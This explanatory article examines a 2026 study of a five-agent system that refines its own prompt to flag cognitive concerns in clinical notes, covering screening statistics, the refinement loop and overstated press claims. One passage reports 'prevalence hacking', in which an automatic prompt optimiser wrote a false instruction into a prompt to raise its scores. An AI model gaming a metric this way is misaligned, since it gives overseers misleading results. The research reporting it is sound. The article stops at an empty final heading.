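# The 2026 npj Digital Medicine study of AI that finds signs of cognitive decline in clinical notes

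## What did the study set out to do?

In January 2026 a team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Massachusetts, published a study of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that looks for signs of cognitive decline in clinical notes. These notes are the free text that clinicians write about a visit, an examination or a hospital stay. According to the network's news release, *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline*, the system left 98% of the patients whose records clinicians had marked as free of such signs unflagged in the validation test, but it flagged only 62% of the patients whose records contained them.

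The paper, whose title begins *An autonomous agentic workflow for clinical detection of cognitive concerns*, appeared online in *npj Digital Medicine* on 7 January, as HealthDay (2026) reported. Jiazi Tian, a data scientist at the network, is the first of its thirteen authors. The corresponding author is Hossein Estiri, who directs the network's Clinical Augmented Intelligence (CLAI) research group. Estiri and the neurologist Lidia Moura have done most of the public explaining. The US National Institutes of Health funded the work, and the authors declare no competing interests. The study's figures given here come from the authors' public accounts and press reports, not the journal article.

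The team's clinical aim was to find patients who might need a formal assessment, using text already in their records. In TechTarget's *How a multi-agent AI system can help identify cognitive decline*, Moura described the system as a broad screening tool that does not replace diagnosis. The technical aim was to find out whether such a system could refine its own instructions, which otherwise takes clinicians many rounds of trial and error.

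The system looks for *cognitive concerns*, meaning evidence in a patient's record of trouble with memory, thinking or related behaviour. A concern is not a diagnosis, so a note that a patient's daughter said he got lost on the way home counts as a concern even if nobody has tested him.

### Why impairment goes undiagnosed

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in thinking that leaves daily independence largely intact. Someone with MCI may repeat questions and lose track of a conversation but still cook and pay the bills. People with dementia lose that independence. Kim, McConeghy and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring mild cognitive impairment using routinely collected health‐care data* that 15% to 20% of older adults have MCI, with the rate rising from 6.7% at ages 60 to 64 to 25.2% at ages 80 to 84.

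Both conditions often go undiagnosed. In *Undiagnosed dementia and mortality among older adults in the United States*, Aliberti, Avelino‐Silva and colleagues (2026) used cognitive tests and relatives' reports from a 2016 national survey to identify people aged 65 and over with dementia. Of these, 45.1% reported no diagnosis from a clinician. In Brazil the share was 76.1%. In Singapore it fell from 70.6% in 2013 to 51.5% in 2023, according to *Prevalence of dementia in Singapore*. MCI is diagnosed much less often. In *MCI is underdiagnosed among Medicare beneficiaries in the United States*, Couch, Ugoh and colleagues (2025) followed people on Medicare, the US public insurance for older adults, whose survey results were consistent with MCI. Only 10.6% had the diagnosis in their insurance claims.

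These figures combine several different failures. Qian, Gavulic and Chen (2026), in *Dementia Diagnosis Underreporting and Downstream Care Engagement and Planning*, linked Medicare claims to the same US survey that Aliberti and colleagues used. Among people with probable dementia who answered for themselves and had a dementia diagnosis in their claims, 67% did not report the diagnosis. Stigma may explain part of this, and clinicians may also record a suspicion without clearly telling the patient. So some of the "undiagnosed" people in the survey very likely had a diagnosis on file. The MCI figure has a different weakness, since clinicians often recognise MCI without entering the code for it. Doctors probably miss impairment less often than either figure suggests, and much of the problem arises after someone notices it.

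According to *Adaptive pathways for multimodal community-based detection of cognitive impairment*, general practitioners usually recognise cognitive decline but are often kept from starting a work-up by short appointments, payment rules, uncertainty about subtle cases, reluctance to attach a stigmatised label, the assumption that forgetfulness is normal ageing, and a shortage of specialists. Routine check-ups do little to make up for this. Medicare's annual wellness visit must include a cognitive assessment, but only 23% to 34% of eligible people have the visit and fewer than 30% of visits include the assessment, according to *Enhancing Dementia Care in Primary Care*. Together, these figures imply that about one in ten eligible people at most gets a cognitive assessment through the visit.

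Standard tests also take a lot of staff time. The research group points out in CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026) that the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short set of questions on memory and orientation, needs a trained person and an in-person visit. The group wants to catch decline early partly because new Alzheimer's drugs such as lecanemab work best early in the disease.

### Signs that stay in the notes

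A clinician can write down a symptom without following it up. *Development and Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Annotation Tool* (Noori, Magdamo and colleagues, 2022), a study at the same hospital network with Moura among its authors, gives several reasons. The clinician may lack time or expertise, or may see the matter as someone else's job. The patient may resist, or the available treatments may seem too limited to justify a referral. The symptom is then recorded only in free text, not in the diagnosis codes or medication lists.

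An invented example shows what such a note might look like:

> 76M, blood pressure follow-up. 142/84, says he takes his tablets "most days." Two refills missed since spring. Daughter came along today. She now handles his bank letters after a mix-up with the rent. Asked me twice when the next visit is. Pleasant, no complaints. Continue current dose, return in 3 months.

The visit was about blood pressure and will be coded that way. A search for "memory" or "dementia" would miss the note. Yet the missed refills, the rent and the repeated question, read together, would give a neurologist reason to test this man. In Fierce Healthcare's *Study*, Moura gave the similar examples of a missed appointment and a change in how a patient tells their story.

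Clinical notes can record memory complaints long before a dementia diagnosis. *Real-World Insights Into Dementia Diagnosis Trajectory and Clinical Practice Patterns* (Paek, Fortinsky and colleagues, 2025) traced 581 outpatients at the University of Connecticut's health centre from the first memory complaint in their notes to a dementia diagnosis. The median gap was 342 days, and the median patient had three complaints on record by then. The researchers left out 149 people who complained and were diagnosed on the same day, so the typical wait across everyone was shorter. But they could only count people who were eventually diagnosed.

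Cognitive concerns recorded in clinical notes are hard to find because there are too many notes to read by hand. In *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records*, Wang, Amariglio and colleagues (2026) searched 605,177 notes at Mass General Brigham, all about older people who later scored normally on a cognitive test. About 1.2% of the notes mentioned a cognitive concern.

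### Language models, prompts and agents

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large amount of text and produces text in response to an input. Given the blood-pressure note and a question about the patient's thinking, it might output "yes" and cite the trouble with the rent. Older software matched fixed keywords, whereas a language model can detect the same concern in many different wordings. This is useful for clinical notes because each clinician has their own shorthand.

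A *prompt* is the set of written instructions given to a model. A simple one might read, "Does this passage mention a concern about the patient's memory or thinking? Answer yes or no, and copy out the relevant words." Wang and Tian, who worked on both studies, used prompts with those two parts in the search of 605,177 notes. Wang and colleagues found that stricter prompts made one of their models raise fewer false alarms but miss more real concerns, and no wording removed the errors entirely. Finding a good balance between the two kinds of error takes clinical knowledge and patience.

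The Mass General Brigham team used *agents* for this job. In this study, an agent is a language-model call with a fixed role. For instance, one agent classifies whether a patient's notes contain a concern, and another examines cases the first one missed. The team has released its software for refining prompts automatically under the name *Pythia*. A hospital with its own labelled records could use Pythia to develop a prompt suited to how its doctors write.

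### What the accuracy figures measure

Researchers score a screening system by comparing its answer for each patient with a human judgement, called the *reference label*. If a clinician marks a chart "concern present" and the system outputs "no", that counts as a miss.

*An Electronic Health Record Algorithm’s Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment* (Kistler, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of these measures for a simpler screen, which flagged primary-care patients in North Carolina who had a relevant diagnosis code or a prescription for a dementia drug. Trained staff also reviewed the charts of 523 patients and found 45 with dementia or MCI. The screen flagged 36 patients, including 27 of those 45.

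| Measure | Meaning | Kistler and colleagues' screen |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of the group that has the condition | 45 of 523, or 8.6% |
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the condition whom the test flags | 27 of 45, or 60% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged | 469 of 478, or 98.1% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged people who have the condition | 27 of 36, or 75% |
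| F1 score | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67 |

PPV depends on how common impairment is as well as on the test. One flag in four was wrong despite a specificity of 98.1%, because people without impairment outnumbered people with it by more than ten to one. Even a small error rate among them produced nine false alarms, compared with 27 correct flags.

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is low when either sensitivity or PPV is low. A screen that flagged all 523 patients would have a sensitivity of 100% but a PPV of 8.6%, which gives an F1 of about 0.16. The score does not depend on how many people a test correctly leaves unflagged.

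### The data and the two approaches

The team used more than 3,300 notes from 200 anonymised patients. According to Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?*, the notes covered three years and included clinic visits, progress notes and discharge summaries. They came from a hospital registry in which clinicians had already reviewed each patient's chart and recorded whether it showed a cognitive concern. The team used those judgements as the reference labels. Fierce Healthcare reported that the human reviewers had the complete medical record, whereas the system had only the notes.

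The researchers divided the records into two sets. They used the *refinement set*, half positive and half negative, to improve the prompt. They then tested the finished prompt on the *validation set*, separate records of which about a third were positive. They could revise the prompt to correct errors on the refinement set, but errors on the validation set counted toward the final results.

The team meant the one-third share to resemble real care. It is far above the 8.6% that Kistler and colleagues' reviewers found in ordinary primary care, although those reviewers were looking for dementia or MCI rather than the broader category of concern. Both sets came from the same hospital network and the same three years, so the validation test measured how well the prompt worked on unseen records, but not how well it would work where doctors write differently.

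The study compared two ways of developing a prompt. In the first, experts refined the wording by hand across three language models. TechTarget reported that the project began with this method, which the team found inconsistent and hard to scale. In the second, five AI agents refined the prompt among themselves. The agents did better on the refinement set, but the experts did better on the validation set.

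CLAI states that the whole agent system runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can download it, so a hospital can run it on its own computers and keep patients' notes in-house. Fierce Healthcare also names Med42, a version of Llama with extra training on clinical text, which may have been one of the three models in the experts' arm. If the two arms used different models, any difference in their results could be due to the models as well as to who wrote the prompt.

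The team calls the system "fully autonomous". The agents rewrote the prompt without human help, but they did so by checking their answers against labels that clinicians had already supplied.

### A test on old records

In this retrospective study, the researchers ran the system on notes about past care. It did not flag patients for follow-up or send alerts to doctors. Live Science reported that the system was not in clinical use when the paper came out. With this design, the researchers could not determine whether such flags would lead to a diagnosis or better care.

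It also tested whether a concern was documented, not whether the patient was impaired. No one examined the 200 patients for the study. Kim and colleagues warn against treating the two as interchangeable, because what clinicians write down depends on who gets to see a doctor and how that doctor keeps records. Impairment can go undocumented, and clinicians can document concerns about people who are healthy. In the earlier work at the same network, Noori and colleagues labelled a patient as impaired if the notes documented any suspicion, even if a cognitive evaluation came back normal. The npj team may have used a different criterion, but concerns about healthy people are common in these records. Wang and colleagues studied 15,750 older adults with normal test scores and found that 13.8% had a documented concern in the preceding year.

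Other people are impaired but have said nothing about it. Among the Americans with undiagnosed dementia in Aliberti and colleagues' survey, 39% neither rated their memory as poor or fair nor reported that it had worsened. Unless a relative or clinician had raised the matter, such a patient's notes might contain no signs of decline, and a test like this one would count the AI as correct for not flagging the patient.

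## How do the five agents improve their own instructions?

Pythia improves a prompt by trial and error on records that clinicians have already labelled. One agent classifies the records using the current prompt, and the software compares its answers with the labels. Other agents then explain the mistakes and use those explanations to rewrite the prompt. The cycle repeats until the prompt is accurate enough or the software reaches its limit on rounds.

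The research group described this procedure in detail in February 2026 in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues), which applied Pythia to three other symptoms: shortness of breath, chest pain and the "brain fog" that can follow COVID-19. Unlike the January study, it used Llama 3.1 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters as the 8B version, and started from a prompt that contained only the name of the symptom. It also gave the model one note per patient, while the January study averaged more than 16. The steps described here are therefore Pythia's general method, and the January run may have used different settings, such as another limit on the number of rounds.

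### What happens in each round

A user first supplies a starting prompt, a written operating procedure for the task, the labelled records and two thresholds, one for sensitivity and one for specificity. All five agents run on the same language model, but each has its own fixed instructions. A round goes as follows:

1. The *Specialist* classifies every record in the refinement set as showing a concern or not.
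2. The software compares these answers with the reference labels and computes sensitivity and specificity.
3. If both figures meet their thresholds, the loop stops and the current prompt is the final one.
4. Otherwise the software works on whichever figure is too low. If both are too low, it works on sensitivity.
5. An *Improver* writes a critique of each error of the relevant kind. The Sensitivity Improver takes the missed concerns and points out evidence that the Specialist overlooked. The Specificity Improver takes the false alarms and points out evidence against a concern.
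6. A *Summarizer* turns the useful critiques into a new prompt. The Sensitivity Summarizer adds signs to look for, while the Specificity Summarizer tightens the criteria and adds exclusions.

The five agents are thus one Specialist, two Improvers and two Summarizers, and only three of them work in any one round.

The software also computes the F1 score, 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of records whose concerns were found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of records whose concerns were missed. Cagan and colleagues write the last step of the round as Pₜ₊₁ = g(C, Pₜ, S), where Pₜ is the prompt in round t, C is the set of critiques, S is the operating procedure and g is the Summarizer. The process changes only the wording of the prompt, not the model's parameters.

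Prioritizing sensitivity makes sense for a screening tool. A clinician can look into a false alarm and dismiss it, but nobody is likely to recheck a patient the system didn't flag.

The invented blood-pressure visit from the previous section shows what a critique might contain. Suppose the starting prompt is "Does this record mention a concern about the patient's memory or thinking?" The Specialist might output "no", because the note never mentions memory. If the clinician's label is "yes", the record goes to the Sensitivity Improver, which might produce this:

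> The patient's daughter took over the bank letters after a mix-up with the rent, and the patient asked the same question twice. Both suggest cognitive decline, although the note records "no complaints."

A rule about bank letters would help with very few other patients. The Summarizer works from many critiques at once, so it can produce something broader:

> Answer yes if the patient can no longer manage a familiar task, repeats questions, or relies on a relative for reminders, even if the note does not mention memory.

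This rule would catch the man in the example, but it would also flag someone whose daughter reads his post because his eyesight is failing. After enough false alarms like this, the Specificity Summarizer could add an exception for tasks a patient has given up for a physical reason.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the refinement set contains 50 patients with a concern and 50 without, and the user has set both thresholds at 0.90.

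| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns found, out of 50 | 38 | 46 |
| Concerns missed | 12 | 4 |
| Patients correctly left unflagged, out of 50 | 47 | 45 |
| False alarms | 3 | 5 |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

In round one, specificity meets its threshold but sensitivity does not. The Sensitivity Improver therefore writes 12 critiques, one for each missed concern. No agent reviews the three false alarms. The Sensitivity Summarizer uses the critiques to write a new prompt. With this prompt, the model finds eight more concerns in round two and raises two more false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity now both meet their thresholds, so the loop stops. If the model can classify each patient in one call, the run takes 213 calls: 200 classifications, 12 critiques and one rewrite.

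A rewrite can also make the prompt worse. If the second prompt had found 46 concerns but raised 20 false alarms, F1 would have fallen from 0.84 to 0.79. When F1 falls, Pythia returns to the previous prompt and tries another rewrite. The Summarizer receives the failed version as an example of what to avoid.

This check is fairly loose when half the records are positive. A prompt that found all 50 concerns but raised 18 false alarms would have an F1 of 0.85, slightly higher than in round one. Pythia would keep that prompt even though specificity had dropped from 0.94 to 0.64. It would then work on specificity in the next round. Because each round addresses only one kind of error, the prompt can swing between too strict and too lenient. In the February experiments, these swings were worst for the rarest symptom.

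The loop ends after seven rounds even if the prompt never reaches its thresholds. Pythia then selects, from all the prompts it has produced, the one with the highest F1 on the refinement set, which Cagan and colleagues call the development set. They specify this set in two places in the text, so the mention of the validation set in one equation for this step is probably a slip. Using the validation set here would undermine the final test, because the same records would be used both to choose the prompt and to test it.

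It is less clear whether the January study included this final selection. The February paper describes it as a standard part of Pythia, but also as a "selector agent" that the team tried as a way to fix unstable runs. Without it, a run that never met its thresholds might have ended with the latest prompt.

### What "autonomous" covers

The agents work without people only while refining the prompt. People choose the language model and the thresholds, write the starting prompt and define each agent's role. They also label the records, which is probably the largest part of the work. Without labels, the software could not calculate sensitivity or identify wrong answers for an Improver.

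For the January study, the labels already existed in the hospital's registry. For the February paper, clinicians had labelled 400 notes for the three symptoms. A study of dental records shows how much work labelling can take. Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, had four dentists annotate 200 notes over four rounds, with a group review after each. Annotators then labelled another 1,000 notes for the final test and passed difficult cases to a senior dentist.

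Pythia saves experts the work of reading through errors and rewording the prompt by hand. People still have to label records, because both methods need them to check whether a change has helped.

The validation test used only the Specialist, because running a finished prompt doesn't require the other agents. The Improvers and Summarizers work on errors that labels reveal, and a new patient has no label. A hospital using the system on its current patients would therefore run one model with one fixed prompt, which would not improve unless someone supplied new labels and ran the loop again.

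The agents do not debate, even during refinement. Text passes in one direction, from the Specialist to an Improver and then to a Summarizer. The label has already determined whether an answer was wrong, so the Improver does not argue about it. Public accounts of the study could lead readers to picture five agents discussing each patient and reaching a joint decision. TechTarget reported that the design follows the way clinicians work together, and quoted Estiri comparing it to "a clinical team that talks to each other." CLAI compares the agents to clinicians in a case conference.

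*Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes* (2025) describes a system in which agents do debate individual cases. A manager agent reads a clinical note and sets up a team of five specialist agents, such as a cardiologist and a nephrologist. The specialists analyse the note separately and then discuss it for up to three rounds. If they cannot agree, the manager can replace the team up to twice. This system needs many model calls for every note, whereas Pythia does most of its processing before it is given a new patient's notes.

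A fixed prompt is also easier to inspect than a new debate for every patient. Tian told TechTarget that the team can see "exactly what [the agents] are thinking and how they are refining the prompt." Clinicians can read the finished prompt and object to a bad rule. The critiques are weaker evidence of what went wrong, because an Improver writes them after receiving the correct answer and may give a plausible explanation of an error without identifying its actual cause.

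### Where the method comes from

Most of the method's parts existed before the study, which CLAI presents as the first fully autonomous agentic workflow for clinical AI. Computer scientists had been using language models to criticise and rewrite prompts for several years, a procedure they call *automatic prompt optimisation*.

The idea of critiquing a prompt and then rewriting it goes back at least to ProTeGi, a method described in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023). ProTeGi runs a prompt on a batch of labelled examples and collects the errors. A language model then describes what might be wrong with the prompt and writes several revised versions. The researchers called these descriptions "gradients", after the calculations that show how to adjust a neural network's parameters during training. Across four tasks, including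 detecting hate speech and sarcasm, ProTeGi improved F1 by an average of 15.3% over the starting prompt.

ProTeGi carries four promising prompts from each round to the next, while Pythia follows only one. In the ProTeGi researchers' own comparison, keeping several prompts instead of one raised the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.85 for detecting attempts to break an AI system's rules and from 0.63 to 0.67 for detecting false statements, with the same number of model calls. Pythia could therefore miss a better prompt that would have come from a less promising start. Test scores in the ProTeGi experiments also peaked after about three rounds, which suggests that a limit of seven is generous.

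*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the analogy with gradients to systems made up of several model calls. It used GPT-4o to criticise and rewrite prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5, whose accuracy on an object-counting task rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. TextGrad accepted a new prompt only if it did better on a separate set of examples.

*AutoMedPrompt* (Wu, Koo and colleagues, 2025) then applied TextGrad to medical questions. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B from 71.6% to 82.6% on questions about research abstracts, but only from 75.2% to 77.7% on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The tests used exam-style questions with set answers, not patients' records.

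*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a more varied pool of prompts by retaining any prompt that does best on at least one example, even if its average score is lower. For instance, it could keep a prompt that is unusually good at recognising relatives' worries and use that strength in a later version. On average across six tasks, GEPA did 6% better than a method that retrains the model itself.

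The closest parallel to Pythia is Chuang and colleagues' system for dental notes, in which each small model wrote, checked and revised its own prompts on local computers. The loop kept the best prompt so far and stopped when F1 reached 0.8 or after five rounds.

| Method | Model that rewrites the prompt | Prompts it carries forward | Records it uses to choose between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProTeGi | Same as the classifier | Four | A sample of those used for critiques |
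| TextGrad | A stronger model | One | A separate set |
| GEPA | Same as the classifier, or stronger | A varied pool | A separate set |
| Dental-note system | Same as the classifier | Twenty candidates, of which it keeps up to three | A separate set for most items |
| Pythia | Same as the classifier | One | Those used for critiques |

The last column matters for how well a prompt works on new patients. If the same records supply both the critiques and the scores, a rule that fits a few odd cases can look like a real improvement. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simple precaution of using half of the labelled examples to find errors and the other half to choose which rewrite to keep. This leaves fewer examples for each step, and the January team had only 200 patients for both refinement and validation.

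Pythia differs most from the other methods in that it handles missed concerns and false alarms separately. The others usually aim for one overall score. With Pythia, a hospital could require a sensitivity of 0.95 and accept a specificity of 0.80, and the software would work towards those targets.

### Do the critiques make the difference?

Experiments with similar methods give some reason to doubt that the prompt improves because the Improvers find out why the Specialist failed. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave the optimiser wrong answers to learn from. If the critiques taught the model about specific errors, the wrong answers should have led to worse prompts, but the researchers found no significant loss of accuracy on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic problems. They think the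 rewriting mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step, and rarely includes a lesson from any particular example.

Melcer and colleagues also found that an optimiser could raise scores with a false instruction. In one set of logic puzzles, the correct answer was occasionally "unknown", but the model gave that answer too often. The optimiser produced a prompt telling the model never to settle for "unknown" because every puzzle had a definite solution, which was untrue. Scores went up because "unknown" was rarely correct. They call this *prevalence hacking*. Pythia's two thresholds offer some protection, since a prompt that always led to "yes" would have a specificity of zero.

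These results may not carry over to clinical notes. The experiments used a single, much stronger model, and finding cognitive concerns may depend more on specific rules than solving a logic puzzle does. The dental study is closer to Pythia's setting, and adding feedback about errors helped only modestly there. Cagan and colleagues compared Pythia with expert-written keyword lists, but not with a version that rewrote the prompt without critiques. That version might do nearly as well, especially if it produced several rewrites in each round and kept the best.

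The labels would still matter in that case, because the software uses them to score each prompt. When Melcer and colleagues also put wrong answers into the set used to choose between prompts, accuracy fell significantly in one of the arithmetic tests.

### Why the team used a small model

CLAI argues that the task does not require one of the largest models, and Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, is small by current standards. Pythia runs every agent on this model locally, which protects confidentiality during refinement as well as in routine use. An Improver has to read the notes that the Specialist got wrong. If GPT-4o wrote the critiques, as in the design of Wu and colleagues, a hospital would have to send those notes to an outside company.

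A local model also stays the same until the hospital changes it. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a study of radiology reports, lists this as an advantage, along with privacy and the absence of per-query fees. This stability is especially useful for a system like Pythia, which fits the wording of a prompt to one model. If a supplier updated the model without notice, the same prompt could give different answers, and the hospital would have to validate it again.

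Another reason Cagan and colleagues give for using one model throughout is that a model should write prompts that suit its own way of working. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) provide some support for this in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*. They used GEPA to refine prompts for models that decided whether a medical text contained an error. The best rewriter was usually either the much stronger GPT-5 or the same model that did the classifying.

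Their results also suggest that smaller models gain less from refined prompts. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, rose from 57.8% to 69.0%. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 56.8% to 63.1%, and the two smallest models, with fewer than 2 billion parameters, did not improve overall. Chuang and colleagues stopped their loop after five rounds partly because small models have a limited ability to improve prompts for rare or difficult items.

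A hospital might get around this by using a larger open model to refine the prompt and a small one to read the notes. Myles and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models could improve prompts for smaller ones when both ran locally. The Mass General Brigham group has already run a 70B model on its own computers. Pythia would need some changes because it now uses one model for every agent. The hospital would need the larger model only while refining the prompt.

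## How accurate was the system?

In the validation test, the system found about three in five of the documented concerns and raised very few false alarms. It had done much better on the records that the agents used to refine the prompt. Performance dropped less with the experts' prompts, which did better than the system in the validation test.

| | Refinement set | Validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records with a concern | 50% | About 33% |
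| F1, agents' prompt | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| F1, experts' prompts | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity, agents' prompt | 91% | 62% |
| Specificity, agents' prompt | About 95% (calculated) | 98% |

The four F1 scores come from HealthDay, and the published sensitivity and specificity figures from Mass General Brigham. The specificity for the refinement set is inferred. An F1 of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 91% imply a positive predictive value of about 95%, and because half the set was positive, the specificity is also about 95%.

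The validation results are the better guide to how the system would do on new patients, because Pythia fitted the prompt to the refinement records. Bell, Macaskill and Loy (2020) similarly warn in *Test accuracy and potential sources of bias in diagnostic test evaluation* that a study may overestimate a medical test's accuracy if the researchers choose the cut-off that gives the best results in their own data.

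When CLAI announced the study, it claimed that its agents "outperform human prompt engineering". It based this on the refinement set, where the agents had an F1 of 0.93 and the experts 0.87. It left out the validation set, where the experts led by 0.81 to 0.74. The agents' F1 fell by 0.19 between the two sets and the experts' by 0.06, so if either approach generalised better, it was the experts'.

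A small part of the drop in the agents' F1 score came from the lower share of positive records. When fewer records are positive, the same false alarm rate lowers F1 more. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at 91% and 95%, the change from one-half to one-third positive would have lowered F1 only to about 0.90. Nearly all the rest of the drop came from missed concerns.

### How few patients the figures rest on

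The public accounts do not give the size of the validation set, but it can be roughly estimated. HealthDay reported 16 false negatives. If those were the 38% of concerns that the system missed, 42 patients had a concern and the system found 26 of them. With a third of patients positive, the full set would be about 127 patients. A specificity of 98% would then mean two false alarms among the 85 patients without a concern.

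| | Concern in the chart | No concern in the chart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 83 | 99 |
| Total | 42 | 85 | 127 |

These counts are an inference, not published data, but they fit the one figure left out of the calculation, the F1 score: 2 × 26 ÷ (2 × 26 + 2 + 16) = 0.74.

Forty-two patients is a small sample for estimating sensitivity. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 75%, so the result is consistent with the system finding anywhere from slightly less than half to three-quarters of documented concerns. Even the top of this range is well below the 91% from the refinement set, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. For specificity, the same method gives an interval of about 92% to 99%.

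Both intervals account only for chance variation in which patients were in the set. They were calculated as if the clinicians' labels were correct, although a later expert review agreed with the system on seven of the 16 misses. They also don't account for differences between this hospital network and others.

The small numbers make it hard to say whether the experts' prompts really were better. HealthDay reports their F1 score, 0.81, but not their sensitivity, and quite different results could produce that score. The experts would have found 30 of the 42 concerns if they had two false alarms, as the agents did, or 35 if they had nine. A hospital might well prefer the second result, which would catch nine more patients than the agents' prompt but add seven more false alarms.

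If the first version is right, the experts found everyone the agents found, plus four more. A split at least that uneven would turn up about one time in eight even if the two prompts were equally good. HealthDay's summary calls the validation results "comparable", which is reasonable if it means that the study did not show a difference between the two approaches. Showing that they perform equally well would take a much larger test.

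The agents' lead on the refinement set is just as fragile. If each of the 200 patients went into one set or the other, about 73 were left for refinement, and the difference between 0.93 and 0.87 would be roughly five errors versus ten.

### What a flag would mean in 1,000 patients

CLAI takes the 98% specificity to mean that "when it flags a concern, clinicians can trust it." Specificity alone can't support this. The relevant figure is the PPV:

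PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Bell and colleagues use a scan for brain aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) to show how much prevalence can matter. In a study of 31 people whose doctors already suspected an aneurysm, 74% had one, and 91% of positive scans were correct. If the scan were equally sensitive and specific in the general adult population, where about 2% have an aneurysm, only 6.9% of positive scans would be correct.

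The cognitive system has a much higher specificity than that scan (98% against 75%), so its PPV falls more slowly as prevalence drops. The table below applies the validation figures to 1,000 patients at three levels of prevalence, to show the results if sensitivity stays at 62% and specificity at 98%.

| Patients with a documented concern | Correct flags | False flags | Missed concerns | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
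| 330 (33%) | 205 | 13 | 125 | 94% |
| 100 (10%) | 62 | 18 | 38 | 78% |
| 50 (5%) | 31 | 19 | 19 | 62% |

CLAI's statement fits the first row well, but in the last row nearly two in five flags are wrong. The system misses 38% of concerns in every row, so it misses fewer at lower prevalence only because there are fewer to find.

The validation set's one-third share might be realistic for a clinic that sees mainly older patients with several illnesses. Ordinary primary care is probably closer to the second row, given the 8.6% in Kistler and colleagues' study. A hospital that screened only older people might fall between the first two rows, since Wang and colleagues found concerns in 13.8% of even those with normal test scores. A hospital that ran the system on every adult could be near the third row or below it.

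The assumption of fixed rates is probably wrong. Bell and colleagues point out that sensitivity and specificity tend to change with prevalence, because a group in which a condition is rare usually differs in other ways, such as how severe the cases are. In a general practice, a patient's only sign of trouble might be one remark in three years of notes, so the system could well miss a larger share of cases there than it did in the validation set. Specificity could rise, because healthier patients' notes contain less for the system to misread, or fall, because notes from an unfamiliar clinic could cause new mistakes.

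Specificity matters most when concerns are rare, and the estimate here is based on about two false alarms. At 5% prevalence, a true specificity of 92% would mean 76 false alarms per 1,000 patients and a PPV of 29%, while a true specificity of 99% would mean about ten false alarms and a PPV of 77%. The 62% PPV in the table is therefore a rough estimate, and a hospital would need data on many more patients without concerns to improve on it.

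### Was it "high accuracy"?

Mass General Brigham said in a news release that the system "achieved high accuracy in validation studies". In medical testing, *accuracy* usually means the share of all answers, positive and negative, that are correct. By that measure, the system was right about 109 of the 127 patients in the reconstructed table, or about 86%, compared with 67% for a program that flagged nobody.

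Accuracy becomes less informative as a condition becomes rarer. At 5% prevalence, the system would classify 96% of patients correctly, while a program that flagged nobody would classify 95% correctly. CAUL OER Collective's *Diagnostic test ‘accuracy’*, part of an open textbook, recommends avoiding the term "accuracy" for this reason.

The research group had this problem itself when Cagan and colleagues used Pythia to look for brain fog, which appeared in 3% of their notes. Some of the prompts found none of the cases in the validation set but still had an accuracy of 95% to 97%. An accuracy of 95% is lower than a system would get by flagging no notes.

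The system missed 38% of the patients it was meant to find, so "high accuracy" is a poor description of it as a screening test. The term does fairly describe how it handled patients without a cognitive concern.

In validation, the system seemed to raise few false alarms but miss many cognitive concerns, although TechTarget quoted Moura calling it a "big cast-net screening tool". The authors told TechTarget that they had expected lower sensitivity because the system's design was conservative. Finding more of the concerns would mean accepting more false alarms. For example, a prompt with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence, would find 28 more concerns than the current one and add 72 false flags. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to patients after they are flagged.

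### Was it as good as a human?

Fierce Healthcare reported that the AI performed "nearly on par with humans" and reached more than 90% of "expert-level accuracy". The second claim probably comes from dividing the agents' validation F1 score (0.74) by the experts' (0.81), which gives 91%. But the experts in this comparison wrote prompts for language models, which then read the notes. The study did not compare the system with doctors reading the same notes.

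Dividing one F1 score by another also makes weak results look better than they are. A program that flagged every patient in the validation set without reading any notes would have an F1 of about 0.50, or 61% of the experts' score. The ratio can also exaggerate an improvement over a weak baseline. Cagan and colleagues reported that Pythia's F1 for brain fog was 331% higher than that of an expert-written keyword list. The scores were 0.25 and 0.058, and the keyword list had flagged every note.

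The main results cannot show whether AI can detect cognitive decline "better than a doctor", the question in Live Science's headline, because the scoring counted every disagreement with the clinicians as the system's error. A fair comparison would give doctors and the system the same notes and check both against a full cognitive assessment of each patient.

### Errors in the coverage

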